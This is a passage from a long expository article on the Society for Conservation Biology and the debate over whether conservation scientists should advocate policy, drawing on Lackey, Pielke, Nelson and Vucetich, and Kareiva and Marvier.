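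Members disagreed about what "informing policy" meant. The European section aimed to give legislators facts, not value judgements. Yet in 2006 the society had given an award to the ecologist Stuart Pimm partly for "aggressive advocacy" of a strong Endangered Species Act. The disagreement resurfaced in 2012 in a dispute over the journal's editorship. For *Role of scientific societies in conservation policies*, Reed and colleagues (2018) interviewed people about what the society should do. Thirty-nine per cent favoured a "science broker" role, in which staff would sit on technical advisory boards or interpret evidence for environmental groups that did the lobbying. They warned, however, that a central staff might narrow and bias the range of subjects.

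### A smaller society in 2025 and 2026

SCB was by then shrinking. In 2009 its own journal had published *Solving SCB's membership crisis by reinvigorating the sections*, a letter in which Carroll, Noss and colleagues warned that the society's way of becoming a global organisation met nobody's needs at an affordable price. Five years later Carroll reported that membership had fallen by more than a third. In 1985 members had joined partly to receive a printed journal, but academics could now read it through their universities. The annual report for 2006 already showed individual subscriptions down by 13 per cent in a year and institutional ones up by about 20 per cent.

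Carroll also blamed the society's structure. Its seven regional sections belonged to a single American organisation that gave them little help with conferences or fundraising, and many government scientists could not afford to attend global meetings. Over the same period, the larger Ecological Society of America held its membership income steady, while The Wildlife Society's fell sharply and then stabilised. Small scientific societies were generally struggling, so the decline is weak evidence about the standing of conservation biology. In the Society for Conservation Biology's *SCB 2015 Member Survey Executive Summary*, 83 per cent of participants called SCB a trusted source of information, but only 15 per cent turned to it for help with everyday professional problems, and 46 per cent thought it bridged the gap between research and management.

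In 2020 the Society for Conservation Biology hired a design firm to examine its organisation and concluded that long-standing problems had "inhibited growth and equity" (*Restructure Overview*). Members approved a more decentralised constitution in 2023. In *SCB Transition*, Adams (2025) pointed to the 2025 international congress in Brisbane, which the Oceania region had helped to lead, as an early success. Adams then handed the presidency to Mwesi Mugerwa, the first president from the Africa region.

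Recent membership figures differ. The Society for Conservation Biology's *A Globalized Approach* gives more than 4,000, while SCB North America gave "nearly 3,000" throughout the second half of 2025. By either figure, the society has lost about two-thirds or more of its members since 2006. Attendance at its European congresses has fallen less. The first, in Hungary in 2006, drew more than 1,000 people from over 50 countries, and the eighth, in Leiden in July 2026, drew more than 850 from 25, according to the SCB Europe Region's *Recap of ECCB 2026*.

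The smaller society is more openly political, at least in the United States. In 2025 its North American region asked people to phone their representatives and supplied scripts for opposing changes to the Marine Mammal Protection Act, the repeal of a rule that protects 58.5 million acres of national forest, and new guidelines for the Endangered Species Act. The region has few resources for this advocacy, and its end-of-year appeal in 2025 sought only $2,500.

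Soulé himself was disappointed by how people's motives had changed. For him the field had always been "a matter of passion and emotion", but he told Sridhar in 2019 that it was unfortunately becoming "more of a career path", a way to get a job and publish papers. The journal and the society he had founded helped make such careers possible, and without salaries, the field would have had to rely on people who could afford to work unpaid. He seemed to accept the change, calling it inevitable because everyone has to think about their own welfare and career, and said he had no serious regrets about having helped to start the field.

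## The case for separating research from policy preferences

American ecologists were arguing over whether a scientific society should act politically long before SCB existed. In 1917 the Ecological Society of America set up a committee to preserve natural areas for study, chaired by Victor Shelford, the society's first president. The committee inventoried such areas and lobbied to protect some of them. Its clearest success was Glacier Bay in Alaska, which President Coolidge made a national monument in 1925.

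By 1943 some members of the Ecological Society of America thought it should do research and only advise on preservation. *History of the Ecologists' Union* (Dexter, 1978) reports that a large majority of those who answered a questionnaire from Shelford wanted the society to keep working to preserve land, but a 1945 mail ballot went against them. *ESA's Fourth Decade* (Miyanishi, 2014) reports that the new by-law allowed the society to give information and advice but prohibited "direct action designed to influence legislation". In 1946 Shelford and others founded a separate body, the Ecologists' Union, which renamed itself The Nature Conservancy in 1950 and became one of the richest conservation organisations in the world.

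According to The Nature Conservancy's *Our History*, the society dissolved the committee to keep its focus on research. Miyanishi writes that the committee asked to be discontinued, and Dexter adds that the chairmen had resigned and recommended it. The parting was fairly friendly, as the society promised the Union its "fullest cooperation" and the two bodies went on holding their annual meetings together. Supporters of separation can cite this as a division of labour that worked, since ecologists who wanted to save land could do so without committing their scientific society. But the members' motives are unclear, and Miyanishi leaves open whether they voted as they did to protect the society's scientific credibility or its tax status. The society also hasn't stayed out of politics altogether. In 2012 it joined SCB and several other societies in asking President Obama to convene a national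 summit on climate change, according to the Society for Conservation Biology's *2012 Annual Report* (2012).

### Policy choices hidden in words

Robert Lackey, a fisheries biologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, was concerned more with how scientists write than with what societies do. In *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy* (Lackey 2007), he argued that scientists have a duty to take part in policy debates, especially if taxpayers fund their work, and that publishing papers is not enough. But he objected to *normative science*, which he defined as science "developed, presented, or interpreted based on an assumed, usually unstated, preference" for some policy.

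Lackey started from the premise that facts don't lead to a recommendation until someone adds a goal. Biologists can estimate how removing a dam would affect salmon, and keeping it may be catastrophic for the fish. But Lackey saw no "scientific imperative" to remove or keep any dam, because the public has to weigh other things besides the effect on salmon.

He wanted scientists to give up words such as "degradation", "improvement", "good" and "poor", which imply that one state of nature is preferable. One of his examples was a forest after clear-cutting. A biologist might write:

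*Clear-cutting has degraded the forest's wildlife habitat.*

In the terms Lackey recommended, this becomes:

*Since the clear-cut, habitat for spotted owls and red tree voles has decreased, while habitat for white-crowned sparrows and black-tailed deer has increased.*

The second sentence is longer, but it is more useful to a reader who hunts deer and no less useful to one who cares about owls. A biologist who writes "degraded" has already expressed a preference for owls over deer.

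Lackey did not think that defining such terms would solve the problem. Even if scientists define "ecosystem health" precisely, readers will infer that any other condition is unhealthy. A malarial swamp and the rice paddy that replaces it can each count as healthy, depending on what people want from the land. Scientists could use the ecosystem as it was a thousand years ago, just before Columbus, or last week as their benchmark, but ecology provides no basis for choosing among them.

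The choice of what to count can also reflect a policy preference. Lackey often saw biologists calculate biodiversity from native species alone. Suppose a lake has 12 fish species, all native. If it loses two of them and gains five that people have introduced, the number of native species falls to 10, while the total rises to 15. Both figures are correct, and Lackey argued that in applied research policymakers should choose which one to use.

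Lackey also listed preferences that he thought biologists commonly left unstated: human-caused extinctions are bad, ecosystems should stay complex, natural evolution is good, and more diversity is better than less. The list closely resembles Soulé's normative postulates. Soulé had declared his values, but Lackey was also uneasy about open declarations by scientific societies. He asked whether a society with official preferences should publish only papers that accept them in its journals, and whether outsiders would still regard those papers as neutral.

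His argument about language is persuasive, but his only evidence that normative science was common was his own experience. He also defined advocacy so broadly that it included "inadvertent" support for a policy, so a scientist could count as an advocate for choosing one adjective carelessly. And evaluative language can be reasonable when the goal is already settled. Biologists working on a recovery plan for the spotted owl can call a clear-cut a setback, because Congress has told their agency to recover the species.

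### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had similar worries about climate research. His university blog took up Lackey's idea in Prometheus' *Normative Science* as one its readers would recognise. In his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), Pielke described four roles that a scientist can choose between:

- A *pure scientist* publishes findings and takes no part in decisions.
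- A *science arbiter* answers factual questions from decision-makers without recommending a policy.
- An *issue advocate* argues for a particular option, and so tries to narrow the choice.
- An *honest broker of policy alternatives* sets out a range of options and their likely effects, and so tries to widen the choice or make it clearer.

A scientist's appropriate role depends on how far people agree about the goal and how certain the facts are. Pielke contrasted a tornado with abortion. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so once a forecaster tells them where it is heading, they know what to do. No comparable fact would settle the dispute over abortion. In cases like the tornado, a scientist can act as an arbiter if there is a decision to inform, and otherwise as a pure scientist. When values conflict or the facts are very uncertain, information alone cannot settle the matter,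 and a scientist who takes part has to choose between advocacy and honest brokering.

Dams raise both kinds of problem. Engineers building a fish ladder can ask an arbiter how fast a current salmon can swim against. But a proposal to remove the dam requires weighing salmon against electricity and irrigation. An issue advocate would campaign for or against removal, while an honest broker would compare it with hatcheries, trucking the fish past the dam, and doing nothing. This comparison would be hard for one biologist, who would need to know some engineering and economics and decide which options to include. Pielke thought committees drawn from several fields were better suited to the role.

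Pielke accepted open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but opposed "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists promote a policy while claiming only to report the facts. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Science Police* describes his 2005 clash with the climate scientists who ran the blog Real Climate. "You act politically but claim not to be," he told them. They rejected the charge and felt he was trying to push them out of the public debate just when political opponents were attacking their field. Their position shows that the distinction can be hard to apply. Even Lackey thought scientists had a responsibility to correct people who misuse their research, but a correction usually helps one side.

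### Bias, trust and authority

Opponents of advocacy tend to make several objections at once. Appleton (2012), in *Environmental Values, Objectivity, and Advocacy*, separates three of them: advocacy is not objective, it damages the credibility of science, and it abuses scientists' authority. Any of these could be true even if the other two were false.

One objection to mission-driven research is that scientists who want a certain policy will, knowingly or not, favour results that support it. In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend submitted a paper to *Nature* which found that plant diversity had not declined, on average, at the local scale. One reviewer worried that journalists would miss the words "local scale", and thought it important "not to pave the way" for the public to conclude that biodiversity was not declining. *Nature* rejected the paper, possibly for other reasons, and another leading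 journal soon published it. Peter Kareiva, then chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, told a magazine that in 30 years as an editor he had seen reviewers readily approve papers with bleak findings, while any paper reporting that things were not so bad "gets hammered".

Kareiva was in open conflict with much of the field, and neither story shows how common such reviewing is. The reviewers' bias, if it was bias, came from caring about the outcome and appeared in private reviews, so a rule against making public recommendations would not have removed it. Such a rule might have made the bias harder to detect, because readers can allow for a preference they know about. Some supporters of advocacy share the concern about bias. *The conundrum of agenda driven science in conservation* calls advocacy by scientists essential, but warns them against misusing the scientific process to promote the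 outcomes they want.

The credibility objection is a prediction about how audiences will react, and it could come true even for a biologist whose research is flawless. Lackey warned in 2007 that scientists could lose credibility through naive involvement in policy. By 2016, he believed that the public and decision-makers often no longer trusted scientists to be neutral (Maven's Notebook, *The use – and misuse – of science*, 2016). Garrard replies in *Beyond advocacy* (2016) that there is little evidence that scientists lose credibility among fellow academics in this way. Surveys and experiments can test the prediction on the wider public.

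No survey could settle the objection about authority. Chan (2008) argues that most policies trade some values off against others, and that society should decide how much weight each value gets, with scientists' votes counting the same as anyone else's. Suppose one plan leaves a species with a 5 per cent chance of extinction over the next century, and another reduces the chance to 1 per cent at twice the cost. Biologists can supply the percentages, but their training does not equip them to judge whether the second plan is worth the money. Complete public trust in biologists would make this problem worse, because people would be more likely to mistake a biologist's values for expertise.

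This is the strongest of the three objections, but it does not justify a ban on advocacy. A biologist who says "speaking as a citizen, I would pay for the safer plan" claims no special authority. Lackey allowed such statements as long as scientists made clear that they had stepped out of their scientific role. Brussard and Tull (2007), in *Conservation Biology and Four Types of Advocacy*, similarly ask conservation biologists to distinguish clearly between data, informed speculation and opinion. Brussard, one of SCB's founders, held a moderate version of this view.

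### The code of ethics of 2004

When the Society for Conservation Biology (SCB) drew up a code of ethics, it had to decide how to rank conservation and science. According to its *Revision of SCB Code of Ethics (Statement of Values)* (2004), 93 people commented on the draft. Much of the criticism concerned a clause asking members to recognise their "overriding responsibility to conservation". One member replied that a scientist's overriding responsibility was to the truth. Another, who supported conservation, admitted knowing the temptation to leave out uncertainties that would weaken the case for protecting something.

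The longest comment came from Scott Mills of the University of Montana, whose laboratory had identified hair samples for a national survey of lynx, a threatened species. Mills wrote that a handful of field workers had sent in hair from zoo lynx, labelled as if it came from forests in Oregon and Washington. The workers' defenders called this a blind test of the laboratory. The leader of an environmental group urged Mills to declare the laboratory incompetent, and warned that refusing would help members of Congress who wanted to bring down the Endangered Species Act. SCB's board declined to get involved. This is Mills's side of a bitter dispute, but the pressure he described is a more serious example of bias than a hostile review, because it concerned whether data were genuine.

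The committee changed the clause to "responsibility to conservation and scientific honesty", and members accepted the final text on 1 August 2004. The Society for Conservation Biology's *Code of Ethics* (2004) has 15 points. It asks members to acknowledge the limits of their data, disclose conflicts of interest, review papers only in their areas of competence and try to correct others who misrepresent their research. It also asks them to "advocate" the use of reliable information and rigorous methods in management decisions.

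Lackey could have accepted all of this, but probably not the third point, which tells members to encourage the precautionary principle in policy. The draft had explained that, under this principle, anyone proposing a potentially harmful action should bear the burden of proof. A member who worked for a mountain-biking group objected that science cannot determine how much harm is acceptable. The committee kept the principle but removed the explanation, referring to it only by name. The code doesn't ask members to withhold policy recommendations or label them as personal opinion. SCB only "encourages" members to follow the code. Some had wanted it to be binding, but one warned that The Wildlife Society had once backed down in a flagrant case after someone threatened to sue.

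### The editor of *Conservation Biology*

In 2012 SCB dismissed the editor of its journal. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science*, citing a report in *Science*, links the dismissal to her attempts at "removing advocacy statements from research papers". The same journalist later wrote in the magazine that the editor had asked some authors to remove such statements. Neither article gives SCB's reasons or quotes any of the disputed sentences, and the society did not mention the change in its annual report's pages on the journal. It is therefore hard to judge whether the board was defending advocacy or objecting to how she treated authors.

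SCB's leaders were comfortable with advocacy. Paul Beier, the society's president from 2011 to 2013, had helped revise the code of ethics. In a piece for the Endangered Species Coalition, he praised a culture in which conservation scientists were free from the "petty obsession with pure objectivity" of some other disciplines. He added that large majorities of SCB members had always supported advocacy. But the journal still published dissent. In October 2012 it carried *Conflation of values and science* (Wilhere, Maguire and colleagues, 2012), a reply to Reed Noss and others. Three of Lackey's former co-authors helped write it.

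An editor who followed Lackey would not have to remove much. Suppose a paper on panthers killed by cars ends, "The state should close this road at night." The editor could ask the authors to replace that sentence with an estimate of how many deaths a night-time closure would prevent, which would be more useful to officials. The authors might still object that they joined a mission-driven field to make such recommendations.

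### Choosing what to study

Research is hardest to separate from policy preferences before it begins, when someone has to decide what to study. Even the neutral sentence about the clear-cut names only four of the many species in the forest. Garrard considers it a false dichotomy to say that advocacy is about values and science is not, and Nelson and Vucetich (2009) reject most of the standard arguments against advocacy. They quote a conservation biologist named Robinson, who feared a slide into advocacy if "values define the scientific questions we ask" and scientists then use the data to defend conclusions that their values had already fixed. Only the second step corrupts the research, since a biologist who studies owls out of love for them can still report that their numbers are rising.

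A set of accurate papers can still mislead. Suppose clear-cutting harms 20 species in a forest and benefits another 20, and biologists study 15 of the first group but only three of the second. All 18 papers may be correct and neutrally worded, with "decreased" instead of "degraded", but an official who reads them will find five species harmed for every one that benefits.

Lackey's solution was to leave such choices to policymakers, except in basic research, but policymakers have preferences of their own. He noted that agencies, companies and interest groups fund most science, and that these sponsors arguably have a stake in the result and often promote "science" that seems to support their side. Biologists can limit a sponsor's influence by reporting several measures, such as both native and total richness, and letting readers choose. But they can report only what they have counted, and someone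 has to pay for the fieldwork needed to count more.

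## The case for open advocacy by conservation scientists

Lackey wanted scientists to keep their values out of applied research wherever they could. Supporters of open advocacy think this is the wrong aim for a field that exists to preserve biodiversity. In February 2007, the journal *Conservation Biology* printed Reed Noss's *Values Are a Good Thing in Conservation Biology* directly after Lackey's essay. Noss wrote that the entire field rests on the assumption that biodiversity is good and ought to be conserved. A former president of SCB, he had vowed as a child to study wild places to defend them, after seeing developers destroy some of his favourites. He thought too few scientists admitted to such motives. Barry and Oelschlaeger (1996) had gone further in *A Science for Survival*. They called advocacy for biodiversity "part of the scientific practice of conservation biology" and warned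 the journal against an "objective, value-free" approach.

The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh also supports advocacy, but in *Values, Advocacy and Conservation Biology* (2003) he points out a gap in this reasoning. A field can have values without its members having any duty to promote them. The values might be mistaken, or promoting them might harm the science more than it helps the cause. Odenbaugh also distinguishes two things that people call advocacy. A biologist can recommend whatever best serves the public's values, which hardly anyone objects to, or what serves the biologist's own.

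Noss's essay contains two kinds of advocacy. Noss disliked listing options and leaving officials to choose, because this assumes that officials understand the science and will act in the public interest. He wanted scientists to say instead that they recommend option *c* to reach goals *a* and *b*. "Whenever we recommend, we advocate", he wrote, but this kind of advocacy is uncontroversial if a legislature has already chosen the goals. The disputed kind is his claim that the present rate of extinction is "unacceptable" and that biologists have an ethical duty to make the case for biodiversity to everyone.

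### Doctors and their patients

Advocates often compare conservation biology with medicine. Pimm, in *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, argues that nobody would want a doctor who was indifferent to a patient's survival. Odenbaugh adds that anyone who calls conservation biology biased merely because it has an ethical aim must say the same of medicine. This is a good answer to the claim that a science cannot have a mission. But medical researchers also guard against their own bias. Everyone running a drug trial may hope that the drug works, which is one reason they try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who received it. Biologists who move pumas into Florida cannot do the same, so they need other checks.

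The comparison is weaker as an argument for recommending policies. A patient usually shares the doctor's goal and can refuse treatment, while a logger who loses work to a new reserve may not have wanted the reserve or shared its purpose. Public health is a closer parallel. Garrard and four colleagues point out that the American Medical Association campaigned for seat belts and against smoking, and that doctors regard such advocacy as part of their profession. These campaigns also burdened people who had not asked for help. But almost everyone values their own survival, and people differ greatly over how much they would give up to save a rare beetle.

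Garrard's group drew a second lesson from medicine. In the early 1990s, researchers founded the Cochrane Collaboration to review medical evidence systematically, but doctors often failed to act on the reviews and patients suffered avoidable harm. Medicine now has a research field on how to get findings into practice. Careful summaries of evidence are even less likely to change what a legislature does.

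### The effects of silence

In February 1989 two editors of the *Journal of Animal Ecology* took the opposite view, writing that ecologists should supply facts for environmental protection, but "equally for environmental destruction if that is where mankind is heading". The biologist Thomas Lovejoy quoted them in an essay that year, which was reprinted with a later one in *The Obligations of a Biologist and Eden No More*. Lovejoy argues there that society would rightly blame scientists who failed to sound the alarm, because they best understand what is happening and what the alternatives are.

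Noss and others add that a scientist who stays silent helps whoever already has power. If a company has a permit to log a forest and no biologist objects, the logging goes ahead. This is true, but speaking also has consequences, and some may be worse. The argument works better against the two editors than against Lackey, who did not ask for silence and thought scientists had a duty to tell the public what each option would do.

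### Nelson and Vucetich's argument

The fullest defence of advocacy came from a philosopher and an ecologist. Nelson and Vucetich, in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists* (2009), collected the arguments on both sides and wrote them out as premises and conclusions. They found that every argument against advocacy had the same form:

1. A scientist has some obligation to serve society as a scientist.
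2. Advocacy conflicts in some way with some aspect of science.
3. Therefore scientists should not advocate.

Nelson and Vucetich accept the first premise. But the conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone, because people's obligations often conflict. A scientist who leaves the laboratory early to look after a sick child, for example, puts one duty ahead of another. Opponents of advocacy therefore also need to show that it harms science more than it benefits society, and Nelson and Vucetich thought nobody had done so.

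Some opponents argue that advocacy damages scientists' credibility. Nelson and Vucetich reply that careless advocates are no more a reason to avoid advocacy than dishonest researchers are a reason to avoid research. They answer the claim that the damage is inevitable with counterexamples such as E. O. Wilson, Stuart Pimm and Jane Lubchenco, all prominent advocates with excellent scientific reputations. The most plausible version of the objection is only that advocacy puts credibility at risk. They respond that a scientist's scientific credibility depends on other scientists, since only they can judge, for example, whether a sample was large enough. Linus Pauling lost credibility over vitamin C because he made unwarranted claims for it, not because he was an advocate.

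Other opponents see a conflict with the nature of science itself:

| Supposed conflict | Nelson and Vucetich's reply |
|---|---|
| Science deals with objective matters, while policy also involves values. | People can reason well or badly about values. Ideas such as "endangered species" combine facts and values, so scientists have to help work them out. |
| Scientists should be neutral. | Neutrality is right for some questions and wrong for others, such as child abuse. A judge should be impartial about a ruling but not about justice. |
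| Scientists should provide facts, not advice. | Scientists select, interpret and combine facts, which already requires value judgements. |
| Science waits for near-certainty, and policy cannot. | Scientists increasingly study how to decide under uncertainty. They can also be unsure how the climate will change but sure that rich countries should emit less carbon. |
| Scientists know too little about the other issues a policy raises. | Policymaking draws on many kinds of knowledge, and scientists have as much stake in it as other citizens. |

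The reply about neutrality is the least convincing, because reasonable people disagree about dams, while hardly anyone defends child abuse. The first reply is better, but it shows only that biologists should help define "endangered", not that they should decide how much to spend on protecting endangered species.

Nelson and Vucetich, who defend advocacy, criticised some of its other defenders nearly as harshly as its opponents. Barry and Oelschlaeger, among others, had argued that because values pervade science, scientists cannot avoid advocacy and so may practise it. Nelson and Vucetich compare this to concluding that bats lay eggs because birds do and both can fly. Research and advocacy both involve values, but that does not make research a way of promoting policies. Yet Nelson and Vucetich come close to the same mistake when they answer the demand that scientists give facts without advice,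 claiming that providing facts "routinely represents advocacy for some position" and that scientists can hardly avoid it.

They had more respect for an argument from social harm. The chemist Sherwood Rowland campaigned against chlorofluorocarbons before anyone was certain what the loss of ozone would do, because the possible consequences were so severe. But this argument justifies advocacy only when the stakes are very high. Nelson and Vucetich wanted a general duty, and derived it from citizenship:

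1. Developing, assessing and promoting policies is valuable and intellectually demanding.
2. Good citizens have a moral obligation to do this as well as they can.
3. Scientists have a moral obligation to be good citizens.
4. The conflict with science outweighs this obligation only on a few occasions.
5. Therefore scientists should advocate.

Supporters of open advocacy note that nobody excuses lawyers, teachers or religious leaders from speaking out, although it may cause conflicts for them too. They also think scientists have no unfair advantage, because a scientist may use knowledge to support a cause just as a philanthropist may use money.

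Nelson and Vucetich call the second premise uncontroversial, but many people would consider someone a good enough citizen if they vote and obey the law, even if they say nothing about forest policy. Some professions also accept limits on their political activity. American federal judges, for example, have to stay out of election campaigns, partly so that the losing side in a case can trust the ruling. Science may be more like teaching than judging, but that needs an argument. The comparison with philanthropists also leaves out the difference between knowledge and status. A professor's title can make a weak argument about panthers persuasive, even though a sound one is just as good from an amateur.

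### What counts as advocacy, and who judges credibility

The conclusion also depends on how "advocacy" is defined. Nelson and Vucetich count assessing a policy as advocacy, on the grounds that assessments often promote or undermine a policy without the assessor realising it. They describe their definition as similar to Lackey's, which covers "active, covert, or inadvertent support" for a policy. But Lackey defined policy analysis separately, as the formal assessment of each option's consequences. If a biologist compared four plans for a salmon river and recommended none of them, Nelson and Vucetich would call that advocacy, whereas Lackey would call it analysis unless the biologist had slipped in a preference.

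Their definition of advocacy is so broad that Lackey and Pielke could agree that scientists have a duty to advocate, if comparing the four plans is enough to fulfil it. Lackey and Pielke questioned whether scientists should use their professional standing to promote the plan they prefer. The citizenship argument does not settle this, because a scientist could do everything it requires by assessing policies without promoting any. If hidden preferences often spoil assessments, that is a reason to write better assessments rather than to promote policies.

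The claim that only scientists can judge scientific credibility has a similar weakness. Horton, Lane and Peterson's *Trust in science* (2025) describes credibility as created jointly by speakers and audiences and, following Aristotle, divides it into expertise, goodwill and honesty. Its example is the Florida panther, whose recovery depends on private rangeland where ranchers worry about losing cattle to panthers. A biologist's doctorate and publications may matter less to these ranchers than whether the biologist listens to them and speaks honestly. In the abstracts of 31 articles on credibility and trust in conservation, half of the references to credibility concerned expertise and only 14 per cent concerned goodwill.

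Nelson and Vucetich distinguish scientific credibility from effectiveness, and could reply that ranchers' opinions affect only a biologist's effectiveness. But their first premise was that scientists have an obligation to serve society, which is hard for a biologist whom ranchers disbelieve, even if other biologists admire them. Their counterexamples are also unrepresentative, because a famous professor can survive a controversy that might end a junior researcher's career.

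### How much evidence before listing a species

Advocates have a better argument that values affect even research that makes no recommendation. It starts from inductive risk, the choice between more false alarms and more missed harms. The philosophers Richard Rudner (1953) and Heather Douglas (2000) argued that this choice requires scientists to make value judgements.

Suppose an agency surveys 200 frog species, 100 declining and 100 stable, and lists a species as threatened if the survey shows a statistically significant decline. Real declines are twice as large as the survey's standard error, the typical size of its random errors. If the agency follows the usual convention and accepts a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a stable species for a declining one, it will list about 5 stable species needlessly and miss about 36 declining ones. If it accepts a 20 per cent chance instead, it will list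 about 20 stable species needlessly but miss only about 12 declining ones.

The looser standard produces 15 more needless listings and catches 24 more declines. The conventional standard is therefore better only if a needless listing is more than 1.6 times (24/15) as bad as a missed decline. A needless listing might stop a farmer from draining a pond, while a missed decline might end in extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse should prefer the looser standard. The agency can't avoid the choice by following convention, because the 5 per cent rule already accepts more missed declines in exchange for fewer needless listings.

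A false alarm can also do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the barred owl, which is displacing the northern spotted owl. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has adopted a plan that permits killing about 470,900 barred owls over 30 years. If removing them does not help the spotted owl, the killing will have been needless.

Some statisticians would have biologists report probabilities and leave the decision to officials. Let *p* be the probability that a species is in danger, M the cost of failing to list it if it is, and F the cost of listing it if it is not. Listing has the lower expected cost when

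p > F / (F + M).

The threshold for listing is 10 per cent if missing an endangered species is nine times as bad as listing a secure one, and 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad. Two officials who accept a biologist's estimate of 30 per cent can therefore reach opposite decisions. The biologist supplies *p* and the officials supply F and M, which is close to the division of labour Lackey wanted.

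This removes much of the problem, but biologists still have to choose a model and decide what to do with doubtful sightings before they can calculate *p*. Garrard's group argued that the tolerable risk of extinction can and should be separated from the probability of extinction, but that even the probability is not necessarily free of values. Inductive risk makes complete neutrality hard to achieve, but that does not mean biologists should choose the values themselves. They can often avoid doing so by giving results under several standards.

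In line with this approach, Lovejoy suggested doubling the recommended minimum population of an endangered species to allow for ignorance, and thought this would not damage scientists' credibility as long as they explained it. Without that explanation, a geneticist could double a minimum of 500, a cautious agency could double it again, and nobody would know how much of the resulting 2,000 was based on evidence.

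### Rules for advocates

Supporters of advocacy think it should have limits. Noss condemned scientists who cite only the studies they like or ignore contrary evidence, and thought an honest advocate had to be willing to give up a cherished assumption. Lovejoy told biologists to protect their capacity for self-criticism. In a piece for the Endangered Species Coalition, Paul Beier recommended that scientists earn credibility through public service, frankness about their values and openness to other interpretations.

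Nelson and Vucetich offered a more exact test. Advocacy is *justified* if the scientist sets out the whole argument clearly, including the value premises, and *transparent* if the scientist uses only arguments that he or she believes to be sound. Take the biologist who wants the state to close a road at night because cars are killing panthers. The argument might run:

- Closing the road at night would save about five panthers a year.
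- Saving five panthers a year is worth the inconvenience to drivers.
- Therefore the state should close the road at night.

Biologists can check the first premise, and drivers can dispute the second, which they might not have noticed if the biologist had stated only the conclusion.

Others would object to a biologist asserting the second premise in the name of science. Chan (2008), in *Value and Advocacy in Conservation Biology*, left such trade-offs to society but still wanted biologists to promote the value of biodiversity openly. On this view, a biologist may say that panthers matter and that the closure would save five of them, but not that science shows this is worth the inconvenience. Biologists could then do most of what advocates want without claiming scientific authority for the trade-off. They could also use a phrase such as "habitat degradation" if they explained the value judgement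 behind it.

Odenbaugh's advice is harder to combine with Nelson and Vucetich's. Odenbaugh argues that in scientific and policy debates, biologists should defend biodiversity by pointing to its benefits to people, because claims about intrinsic value are difficult to defend and may make them look biased. But a biologist who mainly wants to save the pupfish for its own sake and talks only about clean water is hiding their main reason. Odenbaugh could answer that biologists do care about human welfare, so the argument is sincere. It would still be incomplete, and people who later discovered the other motive might feel deceived.

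To bring such motives into the open, Garrard's group suggested that ecologists ask themselves how their laboratory's habits, their funders' values and their own beliefs have influenced their methods. The group relied more on a diverse scientific community to correct the biases that self-examination would miss. Before the 1970s, for example, most primatologists believed that males dominated primate societies. Women who entered the field studied females more closely and found evidence that overturned this view. A field whose members all share one mission may lack this kind of correction on questions about the mission itself.

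Chan saw a related danger in treating biodiversity as a value that can never be traded off against others. Some conservation papers recommended action merely because a species was in danger, without considering the harm to people. Outsiders could see the scientists as "people haters", and many social scientists kept away from the field. Chan advised biologists to admit their own stake in biodiversity when they ask farmers or fishers to make sacrifices, and to acknowledge that fairness and people's freedom to run their own lives are important.

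## The case for conservation that serves people

Chan wanted biologists to consider the harm that conservation can do to people. Supporters of the new conservation go further and want to make human well-being part of the field's purpose. They accept that the science should have a mission but disagree about what that mission should be. Their best-known advocate was Peter Kareiva of The Nature Conservancy. In the early 1990s he testified for environmentalists suing to restrict logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. He later remembered the loggers who, according to Issues in Science and Technology, sat at the back of the courtroom with their children, holding placards that read "You care more about owls than my children".

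In 2011 Kareiva, Robert Lalasz and Michelle Marvier published a combative essay, *Conservation in the Anthropocene*, with the Breakthrough Institute. They argued, among other things, that the wilderness American conservationists revered had never been empty of people. Miwok Indians were growing crops in Yosemite and settlers were raising sheep there when the naturalist John Muir compared it to a temple. Kareiva and Marvier made a more measured case the next year in *BioScience*, which had published Soulé's founding paper.

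### New postulates

Kareiva and Marvier kept a good deal of Soulé. They agreed that conservationists often have to act on incomplete knowledge, but pointed out that since 1985 doctors had come to rely less on personal experience and more on systematic reviews of evidence. They wanted conservationists to do the same. They called Soulé's functional postulates "no less true today" but doubted that they were still the most important ones. Coevolution, for example, matters less in a place where many of the species have only recently met. They proposed five others:

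- No place is free of human influence.
- The fates of nature and of people are intertwined.
- Nature can be surprisingly resilient.
- Communities can share a resource without ruining it.
- Local conservation depends on global forces such as trade.

The fourth comes from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people will limit their own use of a fishery or forest if they can see the benefit and have few chances to cheat.

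Kareiva and Marvier replaced Soulé's normative postulates with "practical statements of what conservation should do in order to succeed". Conservationists should:

- work in landscapes that people have altered
- win public support
- work with corporations
- try to maximise conservation and economic objectives jointly
- respect human rights, fairness and gender equity

The first four are mostly claims about means. Researchers can investigate whether public support makes conservation last without deciding whether evolution is good. But "succeed" implies a goal, and Kareiva and Marvier's goal included both biodiversity and human well-being, so they had changed the field's mission as well as its methods.

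### Companies and displaced people

Kareiva and Marvier called corporations the "keystone species" of global ecosystems, because a small number of them have a huge effect on how people use land and water. Their main example of a useful partnership was the Marine Stewardship Council, which the food company Unilever and the World Wildlife Fund launched in 1997 to certify sustainable fisheries. By 2010 its label covered 12 per cent of the wild seafood caught for people to eat. They also praised the mining company Rio Tinto for adopting a goal of no net loss of biodiversity and monitoring its progress. These examples show that companies will take part, but not that more fish or other species survived as a result. Kareiva and Marvier acknowledged that some companies only pretend to reform. In a 2013 reply to critics, they called it a "testable hypothesis" that working with corporations would bring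 major benefits.

Their argument about rights was partly practical. After India's Keoladeo Ghana National Park banned livestock grazing, habitat quality declined seriously, because grazing had helped maintain it. But they also called it "quite simply, unacceptable" to push people off their land for conservation, and noted that those who lose their land are overwhelmingly poor and politically weak. This objection would hold even if eviction helped wildlife. It is the clearest value judgement in their list, and Soulé's list had nothing like it.

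### The founders object

Greenwald, DellaSala and Terborgh (2013) objected in *Nothing New in Kareiva and Marvier* that Kareiva and Marvier had misrepresented both Soulé and the field. Kareiva and Marvier replied that their critics had misread a "primarily descriptive" article as a set of instructions. This is hard to accept, because they had written that conservationists "must work with corporations" and ended by advocating "conservation for people rather than from people". Their denial that they wanted to abandon protected areas is more convincing, since the 2012 article expressly defended them.

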